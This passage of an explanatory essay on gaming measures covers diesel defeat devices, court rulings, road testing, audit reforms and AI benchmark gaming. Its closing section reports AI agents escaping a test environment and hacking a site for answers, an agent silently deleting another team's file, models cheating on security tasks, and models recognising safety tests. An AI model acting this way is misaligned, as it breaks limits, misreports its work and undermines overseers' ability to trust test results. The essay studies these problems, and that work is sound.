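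### From taped seams to test recognition

The third view needs evidence of real steps between honest engineering and Volkswagen's software. The mildest step is to modify the car that goes to the laboratory but not the cars sold to buyers. Carmakers fitted tyres with low rolling resistance, took out optional equipment to save weight, removed mirrors and taped over the seams in the bodywork. Reynaert and Sallee, who draw on press reports for these details, say that the test procedure left carmakers considerable latitude.

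Engineers can go further and design the car itself around the test. Franco and colleagues explain that the European NOx limit for diesels fell by 68 per cent from Euro 4 to Euro 6, while the test remained narrow and partly out of date. This encouraged engineers to control emissions well under test conditions, but not necessarily outside them. The European test lasted just under 20 minutes and simulated a flat road with moderate acceleration, in a room between 20 and 30 °C. An engineer can make an engine cleanest under those conditions without writing any code to detect a test.

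Other emissions controls weaken outside certain conditions. Many diesels reduced exhaust gas recirculation in cold weather, outside a temperature range that lawyers call a thermal window. In *Various Claimants v Mercedes-Benz Group AG and Others*, the English judge Sara Cockerill (2026) recounts that Britain's Department for Transport tested other manufacturers' cars after the scandal and found no software like Volkswagen's. But many of the cars greatly exceeded the emissions limits on the road, and manufacturers said they reduced recirculation at low temperatures to prevent soot deposits.

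That explanation has some basis, because exhaust recirculation produces soot, which can jam valves and block filters. Renault recorded about 6,000 incidents a month involving recirculation systems between 2003 and 2007, though many did not affect safety. A regulator may not be able to tell from the software whether a temperature limit was chosen to protect the engine or to save money.

In the most extreme cases, the car responds to the test itself. Examples include the timer in the Fiat 500X, Volkswagen's distance bands and the steering-wheel check.

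### What counts as a defeat device

Under American regulations, a device that makes the emission controls less effective in normal driving is an unlawful defeat device unless an exception applies, such as the one for protecting the vehicle against damage or accident.

The EU has a similar definition in a 2007 regulation. It covers any element of design that senses temperature, speed or any other parameter "for the purpose of" changing how any part of the emission control system operates, and that makes the system less effective in normal use. The regulation also exempts engine starting and conditions that the test substantially includes. Its exception for protection is narrower than the American one, because the device must be necessary both to protect the engine against damage or accident and to operate the vehicle safely. But until May 2016, European carmakers did not have to describe their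 emission strategies in the detail that American regulators demanded.

Cockerill remarks that the EU definition is "less than helpfully" worded. Its scope depends largely on what the word "purpose" refers to. If a device only has to sense something for the purpose of adjusting the emission controls, the definition covers almost every temperature-dependent control in a modern engine, and whether a control is legal depends mostly on the exceptions. If the device's purpose must be to improve test results, the definition covers little more than cheating.

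### How the EU court narrowed the exception

The Court of Justice of the European Union first ruled on the definition of a defeat device in December 2020, in a French criminal case against an unnamed carmaker whose software closely resembled Volkswagen's. An expert had estimated that if the cars' exhaust recirculation had worked on the road as it did in the test, they would have produced about half as much NOx but about 5 per cent more carbon monoxide, unburned fuel and carbon dioxide. The court held that the software was a defeat device even if the cleaner mode sometimes came on in normal driving.

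It also rejected the argument that the software protected the engine from wear. The exception covers only sudden damage that creates an immediate danger while someone is driving. Engines clog and age in ordinary use, so if clogging and ageing counted, a carmaker could justify almost any such software.

In July 2022 the court considered a Volkswagen that fully controlled its NOx emissions only between 15 and 33 °C and below 1,000 metres. It ruled that this thermal window was also a defeat device, because Europeans normally drive in colder weather and at higher altitudes. Volkswagen could rely on the exception only if no other technical solution had been available when the car was approved. Even a real danger to the engine would not justify a device that had to operate for most of the year.

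A later case concerned the update Volkswagen installed to remove its test detection. The updated software used full exhaust recirculation at 15 °C, 85 per cent of it between −9 and 11 °C, and none below −9 °C. The court held that even the 15 per cent reduction counted, and that high research costs or more frequent maintenance did not justify it. In 2023 a German court found that the update, which the German regulator had approved, contained an illegal defeat device. On this reading, Volkswagen had replaced one illegal device with another, although the second was public enough to be challenged in court.

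In 2023 the EU court also decided that buyers must be able to claim compensation from a carmaker that installed an illegal device through negligence. Buyers therefore no longer have to prove that the company deceived anyone on purpose.

### The London judgment of July 2026

About 1.6 million owners of diesel cars have sued carmakers in England, and the courts are managing their cases together. The first trial concerned 20 sample cars from Mercedes, Ford, Renault, Nissan and Peugeot-Citroën. The owners alleged roughly 40 devices and said that about seven of them recognised the test, but they did not claim that any was the same as Volkswagen's.

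The two sides' arguments show how differently the definition can be interpreted. On the owners' reading, a device would be illegal even if it reduced exhaust recirculation by only a fraction of a percentage point, for a moment, at −10 °C. Cockerill thought this would outlaw all or nearly all Euro 5 and Euro 6 diesels. Some carmakers argued that they had wide discretion in how they balanced NOx against other pollutants. She thought this came close to letting them do as they liked as long as the car passed the test.

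On 10 July 2026 Cockerill took a position much closer to the carmakers'. According to the High Court's official summary, *Pan-NOx Diesel Emissions Group Litigation* (2026), a defeat device must sense the test or its boundaries and have the purpose of making the emission controls work better in the test than on the road. The owners could not succeed only by showing that the controls worked less well outside the test. Both sides also accepted that the NOx limits applied only in the laboratory.

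Because of Brexit, she could depart from the later European rulings on thermal windows. She still had to follow the ruling of December 2020, which came days before EU law stopped binding English courts in the same way. She held that this ruling concerned an obvious case of test recognition and did not settle what else the definition covers.

She found two illegal devices:

- A Mercedes system that controlled the temperature of the engine's coolant. It worked when the air temperature, oil temperature and air pressure matched test conditions, and it ran on a timer that lasted slightly longer than the test. Mercedes' expert had no credible explanation for it.
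- A Peugeot-Citroën system that split the main fuel injection in two. Its main purpose was to reduce noise and soot, but its settings coincided with the most demanding part of the test, and in road tests it ran for only one second.

Mercedes removed its coolant system with an update in December 2015. Claims Journal's *Carmakers Broadly Win Round One in Massive UK Suits Over Diesel Emissions* (2026) reports that Cockerill did not think the system made the emission controls less effective. Under her approach, a device that recognises the test can therefore be unlawful without proof that it adds pollution, while one that does add pollution can be lawful if it doesn't recognise the test.

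Cockerill also worked out how she would have ruled under a broader definition. Another judge on the case, Constable (2026), lists the results in *Various Claimants v Mercedes-Benz Group AG and Others*: one of ten alleged devices at Mercedes would have been illegal, three of six at Peugeot-Citroën, and four of eight at each of Renault and Nissan. By the owners' count, 12 of the 20 cars would have contained an illegal device. Most of the allegations would still have failed, partly because Cockerill limited "normal" driving to temperatures between 3 and 30 °C and altitudes up to 600 metres.

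Martyn Day, a lawyer for the owners, said the ruling made Britain "the only significant place in Europe" where carmakers could freely sell cars with such devices, according to Gulf News' *Major carmakers escape most dieselgate claims in UK trial*. Day has an interest in saying so, but the ruling clearly differs from how the European court has treated thermal windows.

### What the English courts still have to decide

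On 8 October 2026, Cockerill refused the owners permission to appeal, according to Claims Journal's *UK Court Refuses Permission to Appeal in Diesel Emissions Suits Against Carmakers* (2026). They can still ask the Court of Appeal directly, and Leigh Day's *Lawyers to appeal Dieselgate trial judgment* (2026) says they intend to. An appeal could change the definition, and with it the outcome for many of the cars.

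Compensation is also undecided. Cockerill ruled that owners can sue over a breach of the emissions rules, but more evidence is needed to decide whether the carmakers also broke their contracts. In August, Constable allowed the damages trial due to start on 26 October to go ahead against Mercedes but postponed it for the other manufacturers. Mercedes argues that it owes the owners nothing because they suffered no loss, according to Law360's *Mercedes Says It Owes Dieselgate Customers Nothing*. Under Reynaert and Sallee's model, this could be true of some buyers, since a car with weaker emission controls may have been cheaper to buy and run. Even if those buyers lost nothing, the device may have harmed other people.

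### A range of pollution, a break in honesty

The range view holds up well if we arrange the practices by their effect on the air. Volkswagen's thermal window of 15 to 33 °C was only slightly wider than the laboratory's 20 to 30 °C, so on a cold day it had much the same effect as test recognition. Peugeot-Citroën's injection system had a legitimate purpose but still worked almost only in the test. The incentive is the same across the range, because a carmaker gets permission to sell based on the laboratory result and earns nothing for clean air beyond it.

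The practices differ more sharply in honesty. A carmaker can tell a regulator about a thermal window and argue that the engine needs it, and many did so once regulators asked. Volkswagen could not have won approval if it had disclosed its distance bands, so it had to lie in its applications and later to the officials who questioned the road results. A practice that works only while it stays secret differs in kind from one that a company can defend openly, even if both result in the same NOx emissions.

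The European court's reading of the definition depends largely on a device's effect on the air, while Cockerill's depends on the device's purpose and so is closer to the ordinary idea of cheating. Under either reading, Goodhart's law and fraud are compatible explanations of Volkswagen's conduct, because the company committed fraud and its fraud was also a form of gaming. But prosecuting everyone involved would have left the other manufacturers' thermal windows in place, along with a test from which regulators could learn very little about how much NOx a car emitted on a cold morning.

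## Ways to make a measure harder to game

Each remedy for gaming removes one or more of the conditions that make a target dangerous. Two remedies have been tried on a large scale: Europe began testing cars on the road, and the Indian state of Gujarat tested a new way of auditing factories. Most of the others are supported by argument, much of it from David Manheim's work on designing measures.

### Europe's road test

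A second measure taken under different conditions makes gaming less effective, because a trick that works in one setting may fail in the other. The West Virginia road tests exposed Volkswagen this way, and Europe has since made a road test compulsory for new models. According to its Joint Research Centre, the European Commission had been working on such a test since 2007.

DieselNet's *EU* describes the rules of this Real Driving Emissions test. A driver takes the car on public roads with a PEMS attached, usually for about 90 minutes. The trip has no fixed sequence of speeds, but it counts only if it stays within published ranges for conditions such as altitude gain and hard acceleration. The car has to meet the NOx limit over both the whole trip and the urban part alone, so low emissions on the motorway can't offset high emissions in town. Carmakers must also show that their cars still comply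 in use, for up to five years or 100,000 kilometres.

The limit on the road is looser than the one in the laboratory, which for diesels is 80 milligrams of NOx per kilometre:

- road limit = conformity factor × laboratory limit

The EU has tightened the factor in steps.

| Stage | Conformity factor | NOx allowed on the road, mg per km |
|---|---|---|
| From 2016 | none (carmakers only reported results) | no limit |
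| New models from September 2017 | 2.1 | 168 |
| Original plan for January 2020 | 1.5 | 120 |
| Amendment of 2018, which replaced that plan | 1.43 | 114 |
| Euro 6e rules, adopted in August 2022 | 1.10 | 88 |

The Commission defended the margin by saying that portable equipment is less exact than a laboratory. Campaigners disagreed, including Transport & Environment in *EU must withdraw carmakers’ ‘license to pollute’*. In December 2018 the EU's General Court ruled that the Commission had no authority to introduce the factors on its own, but did not decide whether they were technically necessary.

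Measurement error explains only part of the original margin. The Commission's plan allowed 0.5 for error, but a factor of 2.1 gave carmakers a margin of 1.1, more than twice that. By 2021 the Joint Research Centre thought 0.23 would be enough. Even under the loosest version of the test, though, carmakers had to cut emissions substantially, because the limit of 168 milligrams was less than a third of what recent diesels had averaged on the road in 2014.

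Road tests have drawbacks besides a loose limit. Traffic and weather differ from trip to trip, so results are harder to compare than those from a laboratory. If a trip produces much more carbon dioxide per kilometre than the laboratory test, the rules scale the NOx result down, which allows for hard driving but also leaves out some real pollution. And because the permitted ranges are public, carmakers know which driving conditions the test excludes.

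### How far NOx emissions fell

In *On-road vehicle emissions measurements show a significant reduction in black carbon*, Ježek Brecelj, Gregorič and colleagues (2025) measured car emissions without involving carmakers or drivers. They followed cars on Slovenian roads in 2011, 2017 and 2023, typically for a minute or two, and sampled the exhaust from behind. They used the ratio of NOx to carbon dioxide to calculate how much NOx each car emitted per kilogram of fuel, and used its number plate to look up its emission standard.

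Median NOx was 86 per cent lower in diesels approved under road testing than in those approved just before its introduction. The laboratory limit was the same for both groups, so a stricter limit can't explain the drop. Earlier reductions in the limit had done much less. They coincided with lower emissions among the cleanest quarter of diesels, but the level exceeded by the dirtiest quarter did not fall significantly.

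The road test may not be the only cause of the improvement. Europe introduced a more realistic laboratory cycle at about the same time, regulators were watching diesels more closely after the scandal, and the newest cars had less wear. The samples were also small, with 256 vehicles of all kinds in 2023. But the road test plausibly contributed, since Farren et al. (2025) report in *Highly disaggregated particulate and gaseous vehicle emission factors* that road testing greatly sped up the use of urea injection and similar equipment.

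Much larger samples support this. Remote sensing measures the exhaust of passing cars with beams of light. In *Detected or not?*, Yang, Rushton and Tate analysed 359,502 such readings, taken in four European countries between 2021 and 2023. Many of the newest diesels emitted so little NOx that the instruments could not reliably distinguish it from zero. Yang and colleagues estimated the noise in the measurements by using electric cars and petrol hybrids, which should emit almost no NOx. TU Dresden's *3 Lessons from the diesel emission scandal* (2025) also concludes that new diesels have come close to petrol cars.

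Air quality improves more slowly than the emissions of new cars because old cars stay on the road. Median emissions for all diesel cars in the Slovenian samples fell by only 29 per cent between 2017 and 2023. ICCT's *10 years after Dieselgate* (2025) estimates that 16 million diesels with suspicious emissions are still in use in Europe and the United Kingdom. CREA's *Health impacts of diesel vehicles suspected of using prohibited defeat devices* defines "suspicious" as more than twice the legal limit. So 16 million is a reasonable estimate of how many high-emitting diesels remain, but a poor estimate of how many contain an illegal device, because courts disagree about what counts as one.

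Some cars are also broken, or their owners have tampered with them. In 2023 the worst tenth of the Slovenian diesel cars produced 29 per cent of the group's NOx. To find such cars, the Commission has proposed that every member state use remote sensing to screen at least 30 per cent of its registered vehicles. Yang and colleagues warn that instrument noise can make it hard to tell clean vehicles from dirty ones when most readings are close to zero.

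### Independent auditors in Gujarat

People who produce their own readings can easily change them. Outside auditors are an obvious remedy, but they may achieve little if they depend on the client for business.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with Gujarat's pollution regulator to test a way to make audits harder to game (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013). Since 1996 the state had required heavily polluting plants to submit a yearly audit, and each plant chose and paid its own auditor. Plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees on average, but a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, cost about 40,000. The gap suggests that some auditors were not taking all the readings they reported.

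The study covered 473 plants. About half, chosen at random, kept the old system, while the rest had audits under new rules:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees.
3. Engineering colleges repeated a random fifth of the readings, without warning and usually within a couple of weeks.
4. In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the repeats. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees an audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

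The colleges also repeated readings at some of the plants that had kept the old system. Auditors there had reported that 7 per cent of plants exceeded the limit for particles in boiler smoke, but in the repeat readings 59 per cent did. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings were just under the limit, at 75 to 100 per cent of it, compared with 19 per cent of the repeat readings. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported 29 per cent of readings as within the limit.

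The new rules, which stopped a plant from choosing, paying or dismissing its auditor, reduced false reports of this kind by about 80 per cent. Audit firms that worked under both systems at once also filed fewer false reports under the new rules, so the improvement did not come from attracting more honest firms.

Pollution fell too, by 0.21 standard deviations on average. Most of the drop was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. A few extremely dirty plants under the old system account for part of the difference, and capping the highest readings shrinks the estimate by a third to almost a half.

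The share of readings within the limit barely rose, because the dirtiest plants made nearly all the reductions in pollution. This fits how the regulator punished violations. Its harshest measures, closure warnings and power cuts, made up more than 70 per cent of its responses to readings above ten times the limit, but less than 10 per cent of its responses to readings under one and a half times the limit. Plants that expected no serious penalty had little reason to pollute less, even after their auditors began reporting honestly.

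Duflo and colleagues estimated the cost at about $1,300 per plant and the benefits at $7,300, but called these figures far from definitive. They could not separate the effects of the four changes. Reported pollution jumped when accuracy began to affect pay, which suggests that this change mattered, but it was introduced for all the auditors in the new system at once. The trial lasted only two years, and auditors might eventually have learned to collude with the people who checked them. Plants still knew when the auditor was coming and could run their equipment properly that day.

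### Surprise and secrecy

The earlier worked example showed that people gain much less from gaming a measure when they can't predict which test they will face. The surprise visits in Gujarat are the best practical evidence of this, although they were introduced together with other changes.

A surprise test has to hide everything that could reveal it is a test. A secret sequence of speeds would probably have defeated Volkswagen's early distance bands, which followed published test cycles, but it might not have defeated the later software, which used looser bands and also checked the steering.

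Manheim distinguishes hiding a measure from leaving part of it to chance. For example, a school's rating could depend on two subjects drawn at random from five announced in advance. This makes it risky to neglect any of the five, but it weakens the link between effort and reward, and a school may do badly just because of which subjects were drawn.

Keeping a measure secret works only if people understand the goal without seeing the measure, as pupils do when they know the syllabus but not the exam questions. Otherwise they have nothing to aim for. Secrecy also wears off, because people can work out what an evaluator is measuring from who gets rewarded. Managers may leak the measure if their own bosses judge them by the results. Manheim therefore thinks a secret measure is most useful when used once, after which the evaluator should replace it, as examiners replace their questions each year.

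### Several measures at once

Adding measures helps when important parts of the goal go unmeasured. A school scored only on reading and arithmetic gets no credit for teaching science, art or sport. Manheim argues that even a rough measure, such as hours of art lessons, could stop a school from dropping art. A target for follow-up appointments might similarly have protected the English eye patients who lost their sight.

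Adding measures doesn't help if people can exploit all of them in the same way. A teacher who alters students' answers on a maths test can do the same on a science test. England's star ratings drew on about 50 kinds of target, and trusts still gamed them. Each extra measure also takes time to collect and check, and can leave people unsure what to concentrate on.

Combining the measures into one score can also mislead. Suppose well-off pupils average 80 at school A and 75 at school B, while poor pupils average 60 at A and 55 at B. School A is better for both groups. But if a fifth of A's pupils and four-fifths of B's are well off, A's overall average is 64 and B's is 71. A parent who saw only the combined score would choose the wrong school, and a head teacher could raise that score by admitting fewer poor children. Publishing the separate figures avoids this but makes ranking the schools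 less convenient.

### Judgement after the fact

An evaluator can also wait until the results are in to decide how much each measure counts, so anyone who games one number risks seeing it discarded. Human judgement can catch things that no formula covers. Programmers who review one another's work will notice code that a colleague wrote quickly and badly, whereas a count of finished tasks would reward it.

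An evaluator who chooses the measures afterward may pick whichever ones justify a decision already made. Manheim suggests announcing the possible measures beforehand, allowing the evaluator only to drop or reweight them, and having someone with no stake in the outcome do the evaluation. Even then, people get feedback late. Peer reviews take up working time, and they invite flattery, or backstabbing if colleagues are competing for the same reward. Manheim argues for these safeguards but doesn't test them, so it is hard to say how well they work.

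### Inspecting the mechanism

Inspecting a car's software can reveal why its emissions change, which measuring the exhaust doesn't. Contag and colleagues showed this when they found Volkswagen's distance bands in the code. Inspection makes gaming harder because a cheater has to hide the method as well as fake the result.

European law now combines inspection with testing. The Euro 6e regulation, available on EUR-Lex, deals with cars that emit more than expected under certain conditions, and with whether the cause could be an auxiliary emission strategy, a setting that changes how the emission controls work in particular circumstances. EU rules also let independent parties test cars already in use, so the authorities don't have to rely only on the carmaker's account.

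Inspectors need access to the code and the skill to read it, and they tend to find what they are looking for. A suspicious setting may have an innocent purpose, such as protecting the engine. An organisation has no source code to inspect, so its inspectors may settle for checking paperwork, as Power found.

### Lower stakes

The simplest remedy is to make less depend on the number. Manheim suggests that instead of paying bonuses, a firm could use its performance figures to identify who is excelling and who is struggling, and ask the first group to help the second. In the Chicago schools, cheating in weak classrooms increased when the district attached penalties to low scores, which is some evidence that lowering the stakes would help.

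Lowering the stakes may reduce effort as well as gaming. English hospitals shortened their waits under targets with severe penalties, while Scotland's gentler system achieved much less. The stakes can also rise over time. Manheim gives the example of England's phonics check for six-year-olds, which began as a proposal for identifying children at risk of reading difficulties but quickly became a way to judge schools and teachers.

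Another option is to reward people for reaching a set standard, so they gain nothing by pushing the number higher. But the standard may then become the target. Manheim cites the safety researcher Steven Shorrock's example of airlines that came to treat the limits on crews' working hours as the number of hours to schedule. This may have left crews more tired than before.

Regulators can't easily lower the stakes of an emissions test, because a limit has little effect if cars that fail can still go on sale. They could instead charge carmakers for each gram of NOx, so that missing the limit slightly would cost only slightly more than meeting it. Manheim makes a similar suggestion for climate policy. Under such a charge, carmakers would save money on every gram they could hide, so regulators would still need accurate readings.

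### Does every new measure invite new gaming?

Some truck owners fit devices that send false signals to the engine computer so that the truck runs normally without urea injection. Ježek Brecelj and colleagues report that this can save up to €2,700 a year on urea. They also cite a 2022 study which found that experts can still tamper with vehicles that meet current standards. A road test of the manufacturer's own car would not reveal either kind of tampering.

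A remedy can be worth having without ending all gaming. False reports in Gujarat fell from 29 per cent of readings to about 5 per cent, and NOx from new diesels fell by more than half. A remedy mainly needs to make cheating more expensive than improving. A carmaker whose cars must pass on varied roads may find it cheaper to fit a bigger urea tank than to write software to recognise every possible test.

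Gaming can also return slowly. Manheim recommends asking, before a measure is introduced, how someone could game it, and then reviewing the measure at fixed intervals. This takes time and money, so it makes sense for a pollution limit but hardly for a minor office target.

### Are secret criteria unfair?

Someone who doesn't know the criteria can't work towards them or show that the judge applied them wrongly. Manheim accepts this objection and thinks it applies most strongly to public authorities, which owe people more fairness than private firms do.

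The objection that secrecy is unfair is a good one against secret standards but much weaker against surprise checks. In Gujarat, the pollution limits were public, the auditors knew there was a one-in-five chance of a repeat reading, and they had seen the pay formula before it took effect. Only the choice of plant and the date were secret, and an honest auditor lost nothing by not knowing them. Predictable tests can also be unfair, because they favor firms that prepare for the test over those that do the work.

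Under random selection, a teacher whose job depends on one draw of subjects could still lose it through bad luck, even if the draw is fair to teachers on average. Repeating the draw over several years would reduce the role of luck, and publishing the criteria afterwards would at least let the teacher challenge a mistake.

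## Gaming of test scores by AI developers and AI systems

A benchmark is a standard set of tasks for scoring and comparing AI systems. High benchmark scores are a target for developers, and sometimes a very valuable one. Developers advertise new models with their scores on coding benchmarks, and businesses rely on those scores when they choose a coding tool, as Ganhotra (2026) notes in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, also considers benchmark results when deciding whether a model is safe to release.

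A score can overstate what a system will do for its users. The developer may have published the luckiest of many results, or trained the system on the test's answers. The system may have found a way to earn points without doing the task. Or it may recognise the test and behave differently during it, as Volkswagen's cars did.

### Picking the best of 27 versions

Chatbot Arena is a website where anyone can type in a request, read answers from two anonymous AI systems and vote for the better one. The site turns the votes into scores with a formula that gives each system a strength:

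- probability that A beats B = strength of A ÷ (strength of A + strength of B)

The published scores work like chess ratings. A lead of 100 points means winning about 64 per cent of the votes.

Because users keep thinking up new requests, developers can't simply train on a list of questions. But they can gain an advantage by testing many versions of a model privately and publishing a score only for the version they prefer. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025), which examined 2 million of these contests, found that some developers had done this. Meta tested 27 versions shortly before it released its Llama 4 models in April 2025, and Google tested ten in the first three months of that year.

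Luck affects every score, so the best of 27 scores was probably raised a lot by it. To show this, Singh and colleagues entered the same model twice. One copy scored 1052 and the other 1069, and four other models ranked between them. Two slightly different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models in between.

LMArena, which runs the site, replied in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the two copies' scores were within each other's margins of error. That is true, but it doesn't answer the objection, because a developer who can discard the lower score benefits from random error.

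LMArena has a better case on the size of the effect. Singh and colleagues report a simulated gain of about 100 points for ten versions in one passage and about 50 points for 20 versions in another. Both figures depend on how much the researchers chose to make the simulated versions differ. LMArena estimates a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, enough to win 51.6 per cent of votes against an equally good model. That gain would fade as new votes came in. Luck alone can therefore change the order of closely ranked models, but it probably can't put a mediocre model in first place.

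Developers who choose the version that Arena voters like best keep an advantage even after new votes come in. LMArena considers this choice legitimate because it thinks a good benchmark should help developers find their best model. Its legitimacy depends on how well the votes reflect what people want from a system in longer and more serious work. The programmer Simon Willison thought LMArena's first public response missed the point. He argued that if companies can enter dozens of models and hide the failures, they have a strong incentive to game the ranking, and the public learns less about how good they are at building models.

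Developers can also train on requests collected from the Arena. Singh and colleagues trained three copies of a small model, with 0, 30 and 70 per cent of the training data coming from the Arena. On ArenaHard, a test of 500 Arena requests in which another AI system grades the answers, the copies beat a rival model 23.5, 42.7 and 49.9 per cent of the time. On a separate test of general knowledge they scored 66.5, 64.4 and 65.9 per cent, so the Arena data improved the ArenaHard result without making the model more knowledgeable.

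LMArena objected that ArenaHard involves no human voters. Singh and colleagues had relied on ArenaHard's 98.6 per cent correlation with the Arena's rankings, but that correlation may not hold once developers train for ArenaHard. They also found that, in a sample of requests to the Arena itself, 7.3 per cent of those from December 2024 reappeared word for word in January, so even a constantly changing test is partly predictable.

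The two sides also disagree about fairness. Singh and colleagues call the private testing an undisclosed privilege, and they found no academic laboratory using it. LMArena says it published its policy in March 2024 and that any developer may take part. Several of the researchers work for Cohere, which enters its own models in the Arena, and LMArena has its reputation to protect. LMArena did promise that if a developer has tested more than ten versions at once, the released model's score will count as provisional until the model has 2,000 new votes.

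### A special version for the test

Meta's Llama 4 Maverick model reached second place in the Arena, but the version Meta had entered was not the one it offered to developers, according to reporting quoted in Birchtree's *Meta got tricky with LLM benchmarks*. A Meta executive denied wrongdoing. Months later Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, told the Financial Times that the results "were fudged a little bit". Slashdot's *Results Were Fudged* also quotes him as saying that the team had used different models for different benchmarks. LeCun was leaving to start his own company and had little reason to protect Meta, but he was well placed to know.

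Carmakers did something similar when they taped over the seams of the car they sent to the laboratory. Customers could not buy the version that tested well. This kind of gaming is fairly easy to expose because outsiders can run the released AI model and compare it with the advertised one.

### Why OpenAI gave up on SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems from 12 public software projects. An AI system receives a description of a fault and the code from before it was fixed, then writes a repair that must pass tests the system cannot see. OpenAI released the set in August 2024, after experts screened 1,699 problems from an older benchmark. Most leading developers came to report their scores on it.

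In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting its scores on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and advised other developers to do the same. It gave its reasons in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). Engineers had reviewed 138 problems that one of its models could not solve reliably, and found serious flaws in 59.4 per cent of them. Many of the tests rejected correct fixes. One required a function name that the problem description never mentioned.

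About 82 problems, at least 16 per cent of the set, are flawed. The research group Epoch AI had previously estimated an error rate of 5 to 10 per cent. If the flawed problems can be solved only with inside knowledge, a system without it could not score much above 84 per cent, and the leading score was already 80.9 per cent.

Some systems had memorized parts of the benchmark. Its problems and their solutions are public, and developers train their systems on enormous amounts of public text and code. OpenAI had one of its models question three others, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about the benchmark. All three could reproduce some of the original repairs or problem descriptions. Google's model reproduced one description and its solution when given little more than the problem's reference number.

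Bad tests lower the score, while leaked solutions raise it. A leak helps most where the test is bad, because only someone who has seen the original repair will know the arbitrary name the test requires. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that the company considered almost impossible. Those problems account for 6 percentage points, as much as the leading score had risen in the previous six months.

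Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* now labels the benchmark "Flawed". Epoch AI runs the benchmark without internet access and deletes each project's later history so that a system cannot look up the human solution. These precautions can't remove what a system learned in training.

OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, but later audited that also. In *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, it estimated that about 30 per cent of the tasks were broken, and it withdrew the recommendation. The best score on the public tasks had risen from 23.3 to 80.3 per cent in eight months. If only 70 per cent of the tasks are sound, a system that passes 80.3 per cent must have passed some broken ones, which is possible because some tests accepted incomplete work.

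The philosophers Landgrebe and Smith (2026), in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, use such audits to reject benchmark scores as evidence for general intelligence in machines. The audits do show that the scores are poor evidence of ability, but they don't show that the ability is missing, since many of the tests failed correct work. Landgrebe and Smith also cite scores of about 23 per cent on SWE-Bench Pro at its release, compared with over 70 per cent on the older benchmark. They concede that the newer tasks were harder. The gap had largely closed eight months later.

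### Systems that earn points without doing the task

The company Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-Bench Pro from its rankings because some models copied solutions from the projects' histories, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*. Those models got the answers during the test, whereas a leak puts them into the training data beforehand.

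Researchers call it reward hacking when a system gets a good score by exploiting a loophole. Training makes this likely because it adjusts a system to do better on some measure, so the measure is a target from the start. Thomas and Uminsky mention a program for the board game Go that learned to pass its turn forever, which the rules of its training allowed.

Exploiting loopholes in a test can now have consequences outside it. In July 2026, a group of OpenAI's agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own, broke out of a test environment and then hacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data, to look for the answers to a security test (InternetUA, *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти*, 2026).

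In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan published a comparison of 20 models in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. The tracker gives agents ordinary work in 25 scenarios and measures the share of runs in which they cheat. In *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, Faisal (2026) describes one scenario in which an agent had to free up space in shared file storage. The agent met the request as worded by deleting a large file that another team was still using, and it did not report the deletion.

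The rates vary enormously:

| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

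Cheating rates can vary widely even among one company's models, with Google DeepMind's ranging from 8.0 to 62.8 per cent. A difference as small as 0.8 versus 1.1 per cent probably means little. The rates also depend on the scenarios, and a model that rarely cheats in these 25 might cheat more in others.

Cheating has distorted scores in tests of hacking ability. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) tested 22 models on 23 security tasks, with every attempt checked individually. Without a warning against cheating, the models passed 41.5 per cent of the tasks on average but solved only 26.1 per cent honestly, so more than a third of the passes involved cheating. Only one model never cheated. The strictest warning reduced the rate of cheating from 33.0 to 8.5 per cent, but eight models still passed some tasks by cheating. In four models, a warning increased cheating.

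Earlier audits had found much less cheating. Kouremetis cites a review by the US standards agency NIST that found cheating in 0.3 per cent of the records from one security benchmark, though NIST warned that its method could miss cases. The two figures cover different models and count different things. An evaluator who looks only at the final score will find no cheating. In *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, Britain's AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models for the government, reported cheating in all of its tests of ability. It pointed out that a model may seem to have a dangerous skill when it has only exploited the test.

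Gaming of this kind may also be a warning sign of worse behaviour. According to InternetUA, Anthropic found in August 2026 that models that had learned to cheat in training later misbehaved more seriously in other ways. A low cheating rate is therefore reassuring if the model behaves the same way outside the test.

### Systems that recognise a test

A system can recognise a test and still behave as it normally would. Pupils know when they are sitting an exam, and most still show what they can do. The result is misleading only if recognising the test changes the behaviour the test is supposed to measure.

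A small example from OpenAI's audit is a SWE-bench Verified problem that required a setting its description did not clearly specify. In its written reasoning, GPT-5.2 recalled the setting from a later version of the software, wrote that "Hidden tests will check new behavior," and then solved the problem. It had inferred what the test would check and could write its code to pass, although a user with the same software fault might not have wanted the extra setting.

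The ability to recognise a test matters more in tests of safety. In the system card (safety report) published with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, Anthropic said that the model sometimes remarked that a situation looked like a test. When researchers weakened the internal activity associated with that suspicion, some kinds of misbehaviour became more common. Interfering with internal activity can have other effects too, so this doesn't establish how the model behaved with real users, but it does suggest that the ordinary test results were somewhat too favourable.

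Some invented numbers show how large the error could be. Suppose a system misbehaves in 10 per cent of the situations it takes to be real, and never when it recognises a test:

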